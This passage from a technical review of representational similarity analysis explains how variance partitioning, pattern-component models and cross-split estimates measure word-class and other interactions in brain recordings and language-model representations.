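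The first two terms are the entries of the two factor RDMs. The cross term is zero for every pair if the two factors occupy orthogonal subspaces, meaning that every word difference is orthogonal to every class difference.

If the subspaces overlap, the cross term remains. For example, if *walk* adds 3 to a single unit's activation and being a verb adds 1, the activations are 0 for *play* as a noun, 1 for *play* as a verb, 3 for *walk* as a noun and 4 for *walk* as a verb. If squared distances added, both pairs that differ in both factors would have a squared distance of 9 + 1 = 10, but one has 16 and the other 4. The cross terms of +6 and −6 cancel on average, so regression still finds the correct coefficients of 9 and 1, but its R² is only 57% even though the representation is perfectly additive. A poor fit to a sum of factor RDMs is therefore not evidence of an interaction. Analysis of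 variance avoids this ambiguity because it works with the vectors instead of the distances between them.

Houghton and colleagues found an overlap of under 1% between word and part of speech, which corresponds to a cosine of less than about 0.1. If the word and class differences are equally long, the cross term is then typically less than a tenth of the other two terms combined.

Plain Euclidean distances don't add even when the subspaces are orthogonal. In the first layer, they are 6 for a change of word, 2 for a change of class and about 6.3 for both. Cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, can even be smaller when both factors differ than when only one does. It is 0.34 between *walk* and *play* as nouns, but only 0.07 between *walk* as a noun and *play* as a verb, because the second pair's vectors, (7, 3) and (1, 1), have similar directions although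 they are far apart. Correlation distance has the same problem, since it is the cosine distance after subtracting each vector's mean from its entries.

Cosine distances also depend on where zero is. If we subtract the mean (4, 2) from all four rows, the distances become 0.2 for a change of class, 1.8 for a change of word and 2.0 for both, so the first two add up to the third. They add up only because the four centered vectors have equal lengths. Squared Euclidean distances stay the same wherever we put zero, which is one reason Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte prefer them.

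### What three methods have in common

Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte also explain how RSA relates to encoding models. Let $U$ be the activity table, with one row per input and $P$ columns. Its second-moment matrix is

$$G = \frac{1}{P}\,UU^\top$$

Each entry of $G$ is the inner product of two rows, divided by the number of units. If we divide the squared distances by $P$ as well, they follow directly from it:

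$$d_{ij} = G_{ii} - 2G_{ij} + G_{jj}$$

We can also recover $G$ from the distances if we set the mean of the rows to zero. So an RDM of squared distances loses only the position of the origin and the identity of the units. We can't tell from it whether few or many units carry a distinction between inputs. But if the noise is Gaussian, and equal and independent across units, $G$ determines how well a linear decoder with access to every unit could separate the inputs, however we choose to group them.

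An encoding model writes the activity table as $U = MW$, where $M$ contains the features and $W$ the weights. If $\Omega$ is the covariance matrix of the normal distribution that a ridge penalty assumes for the weights, the model predicts $G = M\Omega M^\top$. Pattern-component models, the third method, specify $G$ directly and calculate how probable the recorded activity would be. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte compare the three:

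| Method | What the researcher specifies | Main assumptions | What it has to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding model with a penalty | Features and a distribution of weights | Activity is linear in the features | A weight for every feature and unit, which requires held-out data |
| Pattern-component model | $G$ | Activity and noise are normally distributed | The strength of the signal and of the noise |
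| RSA | Distances | Measured distances are proportional to predicted ones, or at least have the same order | A scaling factor |

Two different feature sets can predict the same $G$. For example, two correlated features of equal strength can be equivalent to two uncorrelated features of unequal strength. An encoding model's success is therefore evidence for the geometry its features imply, which other features may also imply. RSA has the same limitation but makes it easier to see, because equivalent feature sets produce identical RDMs.

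The factor RDMs sum to the full RDM when the factors occupy orthogonal subspaces, because $G$ is then a sum of one matrix per factor and distances are linear in $G$.

### Pattern-component models

Diedrichsen, Ridgway and colleagues (2011) introduced pattern-component models in *Comparing the similarity and spatial structure of neural representations* because correlations between measured patterns are hard to compare across brain regions. Seven people either moved one of four fingers or received sensory stimulation on it, and the researchers examined whether moving a finger and stimulating the same finger produced similar patterns.

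The model treats each measured pattern as the sum of a condition component (movement or stimulation), a finger component and noise. It doesn't estimate the components voxel by voxel, only their variances across voxels and the covariances between them. If both conditions have the same variances, the expected correlation between the two patterns for one finger is

$$\frac{\gamma_\alpha + \gamma_\beta}{\sigma_\alpha^2 + \sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/n}$$

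where $\alpha$ marks the condition components, $\beta$ the finger components and $\varepsilon$ the noise. Each $\sigma^2$ is a variance, each $\gamma$ is a covariance between movement and stimulation, and $n$ is the number of repetitions. The quantity of interest is the correlation of the finger components alone, $\gamma_\beta/\sigma_\beta^2$.

Suppose that $\sigma_\alpha^2 = 2$, $\sigma_\beta^2 = 1$, $\gamma_\beta = 0.5$, $\sigma_\varepsilon^2 = 0.5$ and $n = 7$. The finger components then have a correlation of 0.5, but the formula gives 0.16 for the measured patterns if the two conditions have nothing in common ($\gamma_\alpha = 0$) and 0.75 if they have a lot in common ($\gamma_\alpha = 1.8$). The model can recover the 0.5 in both cases because it estimates each term separately.

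In the recordings, movement and stimulation patterns in the neocortex were more similar for matching fingers than for different ones. The cerebellum showed no such difference, but its noise variance was 2.5 times as high, which could have hidden one. Diedrichsen and colleagues found that the two regions still differed after they corrected for noise and for the components common to all fingers.

### Which method picks the right model?

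Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte compared the three methods on simulated brain recordings. They generated each data set from one model and counted how often each method selected that model over an alternative, so chance accuracy was 50%. Two experiments tested whether muscle activity or everyday movement statistics better explained patterns for finger movements. The third compared seven layers of an image network.

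| Experiment | Lead of pattern-component models over RSA | Lead over encoding models with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 finger movements | 1.48 points | 1.98 points |
| 31 finger combinations | 3.01 points | 1.17 points |
| 96 images | 2.86 points | 0.85 points |

The leads are small, even though the simulated data met every assumption of pattern-component models. How researchers apply a method matters more than which method they choose. The version of RSA in the table accounts for some distances being noisier than others and for their errors being correlated. In the second and third experiments, it was right about 10 percentage points more often than the next-best version. Encoding models without a penalty did no better than chance once they had enough features to fit any pattern across the conditions, because all such models make the same predictions.

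### Scenes in the brain and in behavior

In a well-known application of variance partitioning to RDMs, *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity*, Groen, Greene and colleagues (2018) compared three descriptions of everyday scenes. These were the actions people said one could perform there ("functions"), the objects people said were there, and the activations in a late layer of an image classifier. The descriptions are correlated in ordinary photographs, so they chose stimuli that reduced the correlations. They drew 10,000 random sets of 30 scene categories, then kept drawing until they found a set with lower correlations between the three model RDMs than any of those. The correlations in the final set were 0.23 to 0.26.

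Twenty people viewed the scenes in an fMRI scanner and later arranged them on a screen by similarity. Groen and colleagues built an RDM from the arrangements and one from each of several brain regions. They then partitioned the variance in each RDM among the three descriptions. These are the unique parts, as percentages of the variance that the three models explain together:

| | Functions | Image classifier | Objects |
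|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement by similarity | 37.6% | 29.0% | 1.4% |
| Parahippocampal place area | 0.3% | 71.1% | 5.3% |
| Occipital place area | 2.6% | 68.9% | 2.3% |

Functions uniquely explain the most variance in behavior but almost none in these two scene-selective brain regions. This may be because people in the scanner were judging the lengths of the lines in a small cross and paid little attention to the scenes. To test this, Groen and colleagues scanned eight people, four of them new, who silently named each scene. The classifier's correlation with both regions increased, but functions still added very little.

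These percentages are shares of the variance that the three models explained together. In behavior, the models explained 50.3% of the variance in distances, so the unique part for functions is about 19% of the total. In a third region, the medial place area, functions had the largest unique part, at 41.5%. But the models explained very little variance there, and the region's RDMs did not replicate across two sets of photographs and participants (a correlation of 0.06), so the 41.5% is close to meaningless.

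The result also depended heavily on the choice of scenes. In an earlier behavioral experiment with 311 categories, the classifier's unique part was 7.1%. When Groen and colleagues reanalyzed those data using just their 30 categories, it rose to 28.0%, almost the same as in their own experiment.

Without such a selection, the number of similar models in a regression can determine which model looks important. *Unveiling functions of the visual cortex using task-specific deep neural networks* (Dwivedi, Bonner and colleagues, 2021) compared brain regions with 18 networks that had the same architecture and training images but different tasks. For each region, Dwivedi and colleagues partitioned variance among the three best-fitting networks. In one region, two networks trained on semantic tasks each explained less unique variance than a third trained to recover 3D structure. They sensibly decline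 to conclude that the region is mainly concerned with 3D structure, because the RDMs of the two semantic networks are correlated.

### Why 435 distances are not 435 observations

With 30 scenes there are 30 × 29/2 = 435 distances, but they are not independent. Each scene contributes to 29 of them, and all 29 change together if the photograph is unusual or its measurement is noisy. An ordinary significance test would treat the distances as 435 independent observations, and at that sample size a correlation of just 0.10 is significant at the 5% level.

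Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte's formula for the covariance of estimated distances shows how much this matters. It applies to distances computed by multiplying differences from independent halves or runs of the data, so that noise doesn't inflate them. If all inputs are equally noisy and there are no true differences, two estimated distances have a correlation of 0.25 when they share an input and 0 otherwise. Each of the 435 distances shares an input with 56 others, so the variance of their average is 1 + 56 × 0.25 = 15 times what it would be if they were independent. Their average is therefore only as precise as the average of 29 independent distances.

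Nili and colleagues recommend two tests that avoid the problem. One shuffles the labels of the inputs, moving whole rows and columns of the RDM together, and checks how often the shuffled RDM fits the model as well as the real one. The other calculates a correlation for each person and tests whether these correlations are consistently above zero, which requires at least 12 people. Groen and colleagues used this kind of test. For artificial networks, separately trained copies could replace people. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* provides methods for testing whether a result would hold for new people and new inputs at once, which is harder.

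Researchers can also use the dependence between distances to gain statistical power. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) shows that correcting for the expected covariance of the distances before comparing two RDMs makes it easier to tell models apart. The correction helps even when it uses the covariance expected if all true distances were zero, so researchers don't need to know the true distances first.

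### Similar inputs make networks look similar

Confounds can remain even when a test is valid. Two photographs with similar pixels will probably produce similar activations in the first layers of almost any network, so two networks can have similar RDMs without having learned anything similar.

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed this with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two networks' matrices of inner products and equals 1 when the matrices match up to scale. They made two random networks by adding strong noise to every weight of a trained image classifier. In the first layer, the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99, while the trained classifier and a copy fine-tuned on other images had a CKA of only 0.95.

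Their correction regresses the input similarities out of each network's similarity matrix before comparing the two:

$$K' = K - \alpha K^0$$

Here $K$ contains the similarities between the network's representations of the inputs, $K^0$ contains the similarities between the raw inputs, and $\alpha$ is the regression coefficient. After the correction, CKA fell to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, with the trained pair higher, as expected.

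In a larger test, Cui and colleagues checked whether classifiers trained on two different image collections resembled each other more than random networks did. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, corrected CKA identified all 50 trained pairs. Uncorrected CKA identified none or 28%, depending on how the researchers made the random networks. From the fifth block on, even corrected CKA identified at most 4%. This may be because networks trained on different images differ in their later layers. It may also be because the correction assumes that input similarity has a linear, additive effect, which Cui and colleagues acknowledge may not hold deeper in a network.

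Whether to apply the correction depends on the question. The correction also removes any similarity between inputs that the network preserves because the task requires it. When the aim is to attribute a representation to known factors, we can instead add the input RDM to the regression as another predictor. The shared variance then shows how much of a factor's apparent contribution the raw input could also explain.

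### Different RDMs, same function

Conversely, networks that do exactly the same thing can have different RDMs. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give an example with four units. The inputs are directions on a circle. Each unit has a preferred direction, and its activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and that direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. The preferred directions are 90° apart, starting at an arbitrary angle $\varphi$.

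We can test the network with the directions 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. These are the activations of the four units for two choices of $\varphi$:

| Input | $\varphi = 0°$ | $\varphi = 45°$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) |
| 90° | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |
| 180° | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| 270° | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) |

On the left, each input activates its own unit, so the dot product between any two inputs is 0. On the right, neighboring directions share one active unit, and their dot product is 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5. In general, the similarity between neighbors is $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$ for $\varphi$ between 0° and 90°, so it ranges from 0 to 0.5. Opposite directions always have a similarity of 0.

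Both networks preserve the input perfectly. If we multiply each unit's activation by a vector of length 1 in its preferred direction and add up the results, we get the original input back for any $\varphi$. But the networks have different RDMs, and the CKA between them is only 0.82. In the first network, all the squared distances are 2, so a researcher who saw only the RDMs might conclude that it represents the four directions as unrelated categories. In the second, neighbors have a squared distance of 1 and opposites 2, as if the directions were arranged in a ring.

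Encoding models are affected too, because they also depend on $G$. A linear regression that predicts the activations for these four inputs from their horizontal and vertical coordinates explains 67% of the variance at $\varphi = 0°$ and 100% at $\varphi = 45°$.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that this kind of equivalence holds for any task that respects the symmetry of the inputs, as long as the layers that read the representation can adjust. It fails if the task treats some directions differently, such as when upright images mean something different from tilted ones. They also prove that the full set of similarities stays the same only if rotating the inputs amounts to rotating (or reflecting) the vectors in activation space. The four-unit network doesn't meet this condition, because units switch on and off as the input turns.

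With more units, the effect can become small. If every unit still responds to half of the circle and the number of units $n$ is a multiple of four, the cosine similarity between directions 90° apart varies over a range of $(2/n)\tan(\pi/n)$. The range is 0.5 for 4 units but only 0.10 for 8 and 0.02 for 16. However, narrower tuning increases the range again, and training can reduce the number of distinct units. In one experiment, 15 units gradually aligned with four directions. In another, a penalty on activity silenced all but four units.

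The effect also appeared in networks trained on images. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce rotated versions of one handwritten Japanese character and estimated each network's $\varphi$ from its units' preferred angles. Among networks with 15 active units, CKA fell steadily as the difference in $\varphi$ grew (a correlation of −0.91), while reconstruction error had no clear relationship to $\varphi$ (0.03).

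Regressing out input similarity doesn't help here. Rotating all the inputs leaves the similarities between them unchanged, so the correction subtracts the same matrix from both networks' similarity matrices and the difference between them remains. A simple remedy, available only when the researcher knows the symmetry, is to rotate the whole set of test inputs through many angles and average the resulting similarity matrices. In the four-unit example, the average similarity between neighbors is then 0.32 for every $\varphi$. Averaging also hides whether a network treats some directions differently from others, so it suits only questions for which $\varphi$ is irrelevant.

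## How large are interactions in trained networks, and how are they told from noise?

A sum of factor RDMs can fit badly just because the factors' subspaces overlap, so we can't infer the size of the interaction from a bad fit. We need the cell means to measure it. In practice we estimate each mean from a limited number of inputs, and part of the estimation error always looks like interaction.

### Where the noise goes

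In the *walk* and *run* layer, word accounted for 17 of the total squared length of 27, class for 9 and the interaction for 1. Suppose we estimate each cell mean from four sentences, and that sentences in the same cell scatter around its true mean with a variance of 4 in each of the two units. Averaging four sentences leaves an error variance of 1 per unit, or 2 for the whole vector.

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance within a cell, summed over units, and $n$ the number of inputs per cell. If we square the lengths of the estimated interactions and add them up, the expected result is

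$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i,j} \lVert \hat g_{ij} \rVert^2 = \sum_{i,j} \lVert g_{ij} \rVert^2 + (I-1)(J-1)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The word effects gain $(I-1)\sigma^2/n$ and the class effects $(J-1)\sigma^2/n$. The multipliers count how many effects of each kind can vary freely, given that they must sum to zero. With two words and two classes, all three multipliers are 1, so each component gains 2:

| | True size | Expected estimate | True share | Estimated share |
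|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 17 | 19 | 63% | 58% |
| Class | 9 | 11 | 33% | 33% |
| Interaction | 1 | 3 | 4% | 9% |

The interaction's share more than doubles. Larger tables distribute the noise less evenly. With 78 words and two classes, the multipliers are 77 for word, 1 for class and 77 for the interaction, so the interaction gains 77 times as much noise as class. With two factors of three levels each, the multipliers are 2 for each factor and 4 for the interaction. If the labels in this three-by-three table were meaningless, the cell means would differ only by noise, and half of their variance would still appear as interaction.

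### Multiplying two independent estimates

We could estimate the noise and subtract it. The cross-split estimate avoids this step. We divide the inputs in each cell into two halves, A and B, and estimate the interaction separately from each. Each estimate is the true interaction plus an error, and instead of squaring one estimate we take the dot product of the two:

$$\hat g^A \cdot \hat g^B = (g + \varepsilon^A)\cdot(g + \varepsilon^B) = \lVert g \rVert^2 + g\cdot\varepsilon^B + g\cdot\varepsilon^A + \varepsilon^A\cdot\varepsilon^B$$

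The errors average to zero, so the two middle terms do too. The last term also averages to zero if the errors are independent, because the expected product of independent errors is the product of their expectations. That leaves $\lVert g \rVert^2$. Squaring a single estimate would instead leave $\lVert g \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2$. The argument holds even if the noise is stronger in some cells than in others.

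The noise still makes individual estimates unreliable. In the example with four sentences per cell, the cross-split estimate of the interaction averages 1, which is the correct value. But if the scatter is normal, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 3.5 and will often be negative. With 400 sentences per cell, the standard deviation falls to 0.2.

Neuroscientists already used this method to keep noise from inflating the distances in an RDM. *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (2016) explains that without it, distances grow with the noise, which makes it hard to compare brain regions or people. *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis* (2026) shows that the product equals the average squared distance between different conditions in different halves, minus the average squared distance between the same condition in different halves.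 The second average comes only from noise, so the method does subtract noise, which it measures in the same data.

In *Searchlight-based multi-voxel pattern analysis of fMRI by cross-validated MANOVA* (2014), Allefeld and Haynes extended the approach from pairs of conditions to whole experimental designs. According to *Testing for interactions in multivariate data*, they recommended it partly because it allows conclusions about interactions, for which classification accuracy has no equivalent.

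### Testing the estimate

Houghton and colleagues tested the cross-split estimate on 252,000 sets of artificial representations in which they had set the size of every component themselves. These are median results for layers of at least 768 units. Scatter is the variance between contexts as a multiple of the variance between cells, and "detected" means that an interval from 200 random re-splits excluded zero:

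| True interaction | Scatter | Estimated interaction | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1× | 0.0% | 6% |
| 0% | 50× | 0.0% | 6% |
| 10% | 1× | 10.1% | 100% |
| 10% | 50× | 10.0% | 100% |
| 20% | 1× | 22.0% | 100% |
| 20% | 50× | 20.2% | 100% |

Wide layers help because the two errors are usually close to perpendicular in a high-dimensional space. Estimates from narrow layers and small samples are less reliable. Across all widths, with 10 observations per cell and no true interaction, one run in twenty gave an interaction share above 6.4%.

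The method removes only noise that differs between the halves. If most uses of *walk* as a noun come from one hiking guide, a random split puts some of them in each half, and the guide's subject matter will look like a property of *walk* as a noun. Keeping each document in a single half would prevent this.

### Interactions that nobody put in

A network may form an interaction even if its training data contain none. Houghton and colleagues tested this on a subset of their artificial languages, in which each possible next token's score is just a sum of contributions from word form, class and context. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 256 units. Some were linear, and others used the ReLU function, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise.

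A linear learner can't represent an interaction in its hidden layer, because a linear function of separate form, class and context inputs is always a sum. The ReLU learners formed one even in languages without a planted interaction. Its median share in the widest layer was only 0.56%, but the interval excluded zero in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. These languages didn't require an interaction, since a wide enough linear layer can produce purely additive scores, so the interaction is a by-product of the nonlinearity. An interaction in a language model therefore doesn't prove that the combination is special in the language itself.

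When the language did contain an interaction, the width of the hidden layer largely determined how much of it the ReLU learners represented. In wider layers, the interaction had a larger share and word form had a slightly smaller one.

### Words and classes in six language models

Houghton and colleagues then applied the estimate to three sizes of Pythia, which learned from about 300 billion tokens of varied text, and three models trained on BabyLM, a corpus of about 100 million words of the kind of language available to children. They used 78 word forms that occur as both noun and verb, and 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object, each at least ten times in each role, in a collection of 41,095 annotated sentences. These are the results for the last layer:

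| | Word | Class | Interaction | Interaction as share of all variance | Interaction within the word and class subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Noun or verb** | | | | | |
| BabyLM 125M | 83.2% | 6.9% | 9.9% | 4.2% | 17.8% |
| BabyLM 350M | 81.0% | 6.4% | 12.6% | 4.7% | 16.6% |
| BabyLM 1.3B | 84.3% | 4.9% | 10.8% | 3.2% | 10.6% |
| Pythia 160M | 68.8% | 7.7% | 23.5% | 7.5% | 23.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 65.6% | 9.5% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 23.9% |
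| Pythia 1.4B | 67.0% | 8.4% | 24.6% | 6.8% | 20.9% |
| **Subject or object** | | | | | |
| BabyLM 125M | 90.3% | 5.0% | 4.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% |
| BabyLM 350M | 89.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 2.2% | 10.2% |
| BabyLM 1.3B | 89.4% | 3.9% | 6.7% | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| Pythia 160M | 82.8% | 7.8% | 9.4% | 3.1% | 17.9% |
| Pythia 410M | 83.8% | 7.4% | 8.8% | 2.9% | 16.1% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 82.8% | 7.8% | 9.4% | 2.8% | 14.1% |

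The first three columns give shares of the variance between cell means. Most of the variance of individual tokens, 56% to 72%, lies within cells and depends on the rest of the sentence, so the interaction's share of the total variance is much smaller.

The cross-split correction matters most for the smallest interactions. For the smallest BabyLM model, with about 17 occurrences per cell, we estimate from the noise formula that the subject-object interaction would have come out at around 8% without the correction, instead of 4.7%.

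The interaction is 0.1% to 0.9% in the embedding layer and grows with depth. This makes sense because *walk* enters the network as the same token whether it is a noun or a verb, and only later layers can combine it with the words before it. The share of class also grows with depth.

Pythia's noun-verb interaction is about twice as large as BabyLM's. This may be because Pythia was trained on more text, but the two families also differ in the kind of text and in architecture. Within a family, model size has little effect on the interaction.

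The last column gives the fraction of the interaction's squared length that lies in the smallest subspace containing all word and class effects. This fraction is 3.5 to 11.2 times what a random subspace of the same dimension would contain. Houghton and colleagues conclude that the two main effects are nearly orthogonal to each other, but that the interaction is not nearly orthogonal to them. This is right, although 76% to 93% of the interaction's squared length still lies outside the subspace.

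### What the interaction contains

To test whether the interaction carries information about class, Houghton and colleagues removed the shared noun-verb direction from every token, then trained a separate probe for each word to tell its noun uses from its verb uses. In the last layer of the largest models, the probes were right 90% of the time for BabyLM and 94% for Pythia. Probes for telling subject from object were right 80% and 84% of the time, respectively. With shuffled labels, the probes were right 50% to 52% of the time.

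Some of this follows from the definition. With only two classes, a word's interaction as a noun is exactly opposite to its interaction as a verb, so any nonzero interaction distinguishes the word's two uses. But the probes also show that the interaction, which accounts for only 3% to 7% of the variance in the noun-verb case, distinguishes them well despite the variation between sentences.

A simpler explanation might be that the two uses of a word follow different words, and the hidden state still contains traces of those preceding words. To test this, Houghton and colleagues used only other target words to fit a linear map that predicts each hidden state from the one before it. In the last layer, the map reproduced 8% to 21% of the interaction from the preceding word alone, and replacing it with a small neural network changed this share by at most 3 percentage points. In the BabyLM models,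 the share was up to 44% a quarter of the way up the layers.

Much of the rest may reflect differences in meaning. A *watch* is a device and to *watch* is to look, so the two uses differ in meaning as well as part of speech. A word usually means the same thing as a subject and as an object, which could explain why that interaction is smaller. Differences in meaning fit Houghton and colleagues' interpretation of the interaction as knowledge specific to a word in a class. But an interaction due to such differences would be less surprising than one found in words whose use as a verb follows entirely from the word and the category.

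### Two timers in ten models

Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, found a smaller interaction between factors unrelated to word meaning. They wrote 100 documents of 48 short sentences that switch between English and German every three sentences and between two topics, house and field, every four. The factors are two timers, which count the sentences since the last change of language and of topic. Each timer takes the values 0, 1 and 2 in the analysis, giving nine combinations. Zhang and Marin-Llobet recorded the middle-layer hidden state at the end of each sentence in ten language models and calculated the mean for each combination.

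They didn't use the cross-split estimate here, but compared the ordinary interaction share with two baselines. For the first, they built surrogate data with no interaction by attaching the real scatter of the hidden states to exactly additive means. They then resampled documents and recalculated the share, so any interaction in the surrogates is noise. For the second, they shuffled the timer labels:

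| Data | Interaction share, average of ten models |
|---|---|
| Real | 10.1% |
| Additive surrogates | 5.2% |
| Shuffled labels | about 50% |

The 50% from shuffled labels is what the noise formula gives for a three-by-three table when the timers have no effect. Falling below it doesn't establish additivity, because a representation with large main effects and a real interaction of 30% would also be far below 50%. The surrogates are the relevant comparison, and they suggest that about half of the measured interaction is noise and the other half, around 5% of the variance, is real. The measured share was similar in five sizes of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, at 12% to 16% with no trend.

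Zhang and Marin-Llobet also fitted additive and saturated models to half of the documents and used them to predict the nine means in the other half. The additive model explained 81.0% of the variance and the saturated model 78.2%. The saturated model did better in only three of the ten networks, by at most 0.7 percentage points.

How can the additive model win if there is a real interaction? The saturated model has to estimate the interaction, and this adds error. If the true interaction has a total squared length of $G$, leaving it out costs $G$, while estimating it costs $(I-1)(J-1)\sigma^2/n$. The additive model therefore predicts better whenever

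$$G < (I-1)(J-1)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The surrogates give an estimate for the right-hand side of about 5% of the variance with all 100 documents, so it should be about 10% with half of them. The real interaction is about 5%, so the additive model should perform better, as it did. By the same rough estimate, the two models would perform equally well if each half contained about 100 documents.

The results for individual networks fit this account. The saturated model predicted held-out data better only in the three networks whose measured interaction was largest relative to their own surrogates, at 2.1 to 2.4 times. Pythia-1.4B had the lowest ratio, 1.5, and the additive model's largest lead, with 66% of the variance explained compared with 51% for the saturated model. When the additive model predicts held-out data better, it therefore shows that the interaction is too small to estimate from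 that much data, not that it is zero.

The two timers' effects also differ in how additive they are. If the representation were exactly additive, moving the language timer from 1 to 2 would shift the hidden state in the same direction at every value of the topic timer. This was nearly true, since shifts at different topic-timer values had a cosine similarity of 0.86, almost as high as the 0.89 between two halves of the documents at the same value. The corresponding similarities for the topic timer were 0.33 and 0.59. The topic timer's effect is harder to measure, but it also seems to depend much more on the language timer.

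Adding one of these displacements to a hidden state changed a probe's output as the additive model predicts. The probe decoded the intended timer value in 94% of cases, compared with 7% for a random displacement of the same length. Zhang and Marin-Llobet also tested whether moving the language timer from 1 to 2 made the model more likely to switch languages in the next sentence, and found no consistent effect. Compared with an equally long displacement of the topic timer, the effect on the log odds of a switch ranged from −0.03 to +0.03 and was positive in five of the ten models. The models' predictions do depend on the schedule, since changing the actual documents shifted the log odds by 1.8 to 4.1. However, the displacement altered only one token in one layer, and the models could still use information about the schedule from earlier sentences.

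### Why additivity might be useful

If the effect of *red* on an image representation is the same for every shape, a classifier that has learned *red* from squares and circles will also recognize a red triangle. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, proved a converse, that a network must be additive to generalize perfectly in this way. The theorem has strong assumptions:

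- Each image has $k$ properties with two possible values each, and a fixed network turns it into a vector.
- Gradient descent trains one linear classifier per property, using the logistic loss.
- The classifiers must get every combination right whichever training set they learn from. The theorem covers two kinds of training set. One contains any $2^{k-1}+1$ of the $2^k$ combinations. The other contains just $k+1$, namely one starting combination and the $k$ that differ from it in one property.
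- The predicted probabilities must also be identical for all of these training sets.

Under these conditions, every vector is a sum of one part per property, and the differences between values of one property are orthogonal to those of every other. The proof uses the fact that gradient descent on this loss approaches the boundary with the widest margin. That boundary depends only on the training points closest to it, so if the probabilities are the same for every training set, all the training points must be equally close. Changing the shape then can't move an image's vector toward or away from the color boundary, so shape differences are orthogonal to the direction that separates the colors. Uselis and colleagues show that changing the color moves the vector along this same direction.

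The theorem depends heavily on the last assumption, that a classifier gives exactly the same probabilities after learning from different data. No real classifier does this, and Uselis and colleagues call the assumption an idealization. The theorem doesn't establish how much interaction a network can have and still generalize well most of the time.

Uselis and colleagues also measured additivity in image models such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and DINO, which learned from pictures alone. An additive model explained 40% to 60% of the variance, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. In dSprites, one of the image collections, the six known properties determine the whole picture, so the unexplained variance can only be interaction. The unexplained share can't be compared with the much smaller one in the language models, because Uselis and colleagues kept only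 the directions that their classifiers use and rescaled them so that a few strong directions couldn't dominate, which gives more weight to small effects.

Models with a higher additive share were also better at recognizing properties in new combinations. This fits the theory, although a better model could score higher on both measures for other reasons.

### Rebuilding embeddings from parts

A stricter test of additivity is to predict a combination that the fit has never included. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, did this for 2,458 sentences from dialogues with assistants. Each sentence had labels for three or four concepts, such as *location* or *genre*, out of 47. They averaged the embeddings of sentences with the same concepts, which gave 90 combinations. They then left out one combination at a time, estimated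 a vector for each concept from the rest and added up the vectors for the missing one. As a baseline, they repeated the procedure with the concept labels shuffled between combinations:

| Embedding | Cosine with the true vector | Same, shuffled | True vector among the five nearest | Same, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
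| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

Cosine similarity is only informative when compared with a baseline, because it can be high even when the labels are shuffled. An untrained BERT model has a cosine of 0.988 with both real and shuffled labels. Llama 2 looks the most additive by cosine, but its vectors all point in similar directions, and it does worst at finding the right combination.

Relative to the shuffled baseline, additivity declines only modestly in SBERT's last layer. Guo, Xue and colleagues report an abrupt drop there, with the cosine falling from 0.94 to 0.78, but the shuffled cosine also falls, from 0.83 to 0.49. The additive prediction covers 66% of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score in the second-to-last layer and 56% in the last. The share of combinations it places among the five nearest hardly changes, from 62% to 59%.

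Additive predictions were most accurate for a recommendation system's embeddings of movie viewers. The average vector for a combination of gender and age group had a cosine of 0.97 with the sum of the vectors for that gender and that age group. Predictions were least accurate for word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. The sum of the vectors for a root such as *weight* and its suffixes had a cosine of 0.44 with the true vector of words like *weightily*.

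These failures don't measure interactions directly, because anything the labels leave out adds to the error in the same way as an interaction would. For example, the sentence labels record that a movie theater's name is present but not which theater it is, and Guo, Xue and colleagues note that the name can also reveal the location.

### A small share of what?

The evidence so far suggests that an additive model approximates the cell means well. In the language models that Houghton and colleagues tested, word and class effects account for 75% to 95% of the variance between the cell means. For the timers, the figure is about 95% after correcting for noise.

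Yet the same numbers look different if we ask what happens to a word when its class changes. Let $b$ be the class effect for verbs and $g_i$ the interaction for word $i$ as a verb. For nouns, both have the opposite sign, so the word's verb and noun means differ by $2(b + g_i)$. The interactions sum to zero over words, so the average squared length of this difference is

$$4\lVert b \rVert^2 + \frac{4}{I}\sum_i \lVert g_i \rVert^2$$

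The two terms have the same ratio as the class and interaction shares. In Pythia 1.4B, those shares are 8.4% and 24.6%, so only a quarter of the average noun-verb difference is common to all words, and the rest is specific to the word. Across the six models, the word-specific part is 59% to 75% for noun and verb and 48% to 63% for subject and object. An additive model predicts the representation of *walk* as a verb well, mainly because it includes a term for the word *walk*, but it predicts the change from noun to verb poorly.

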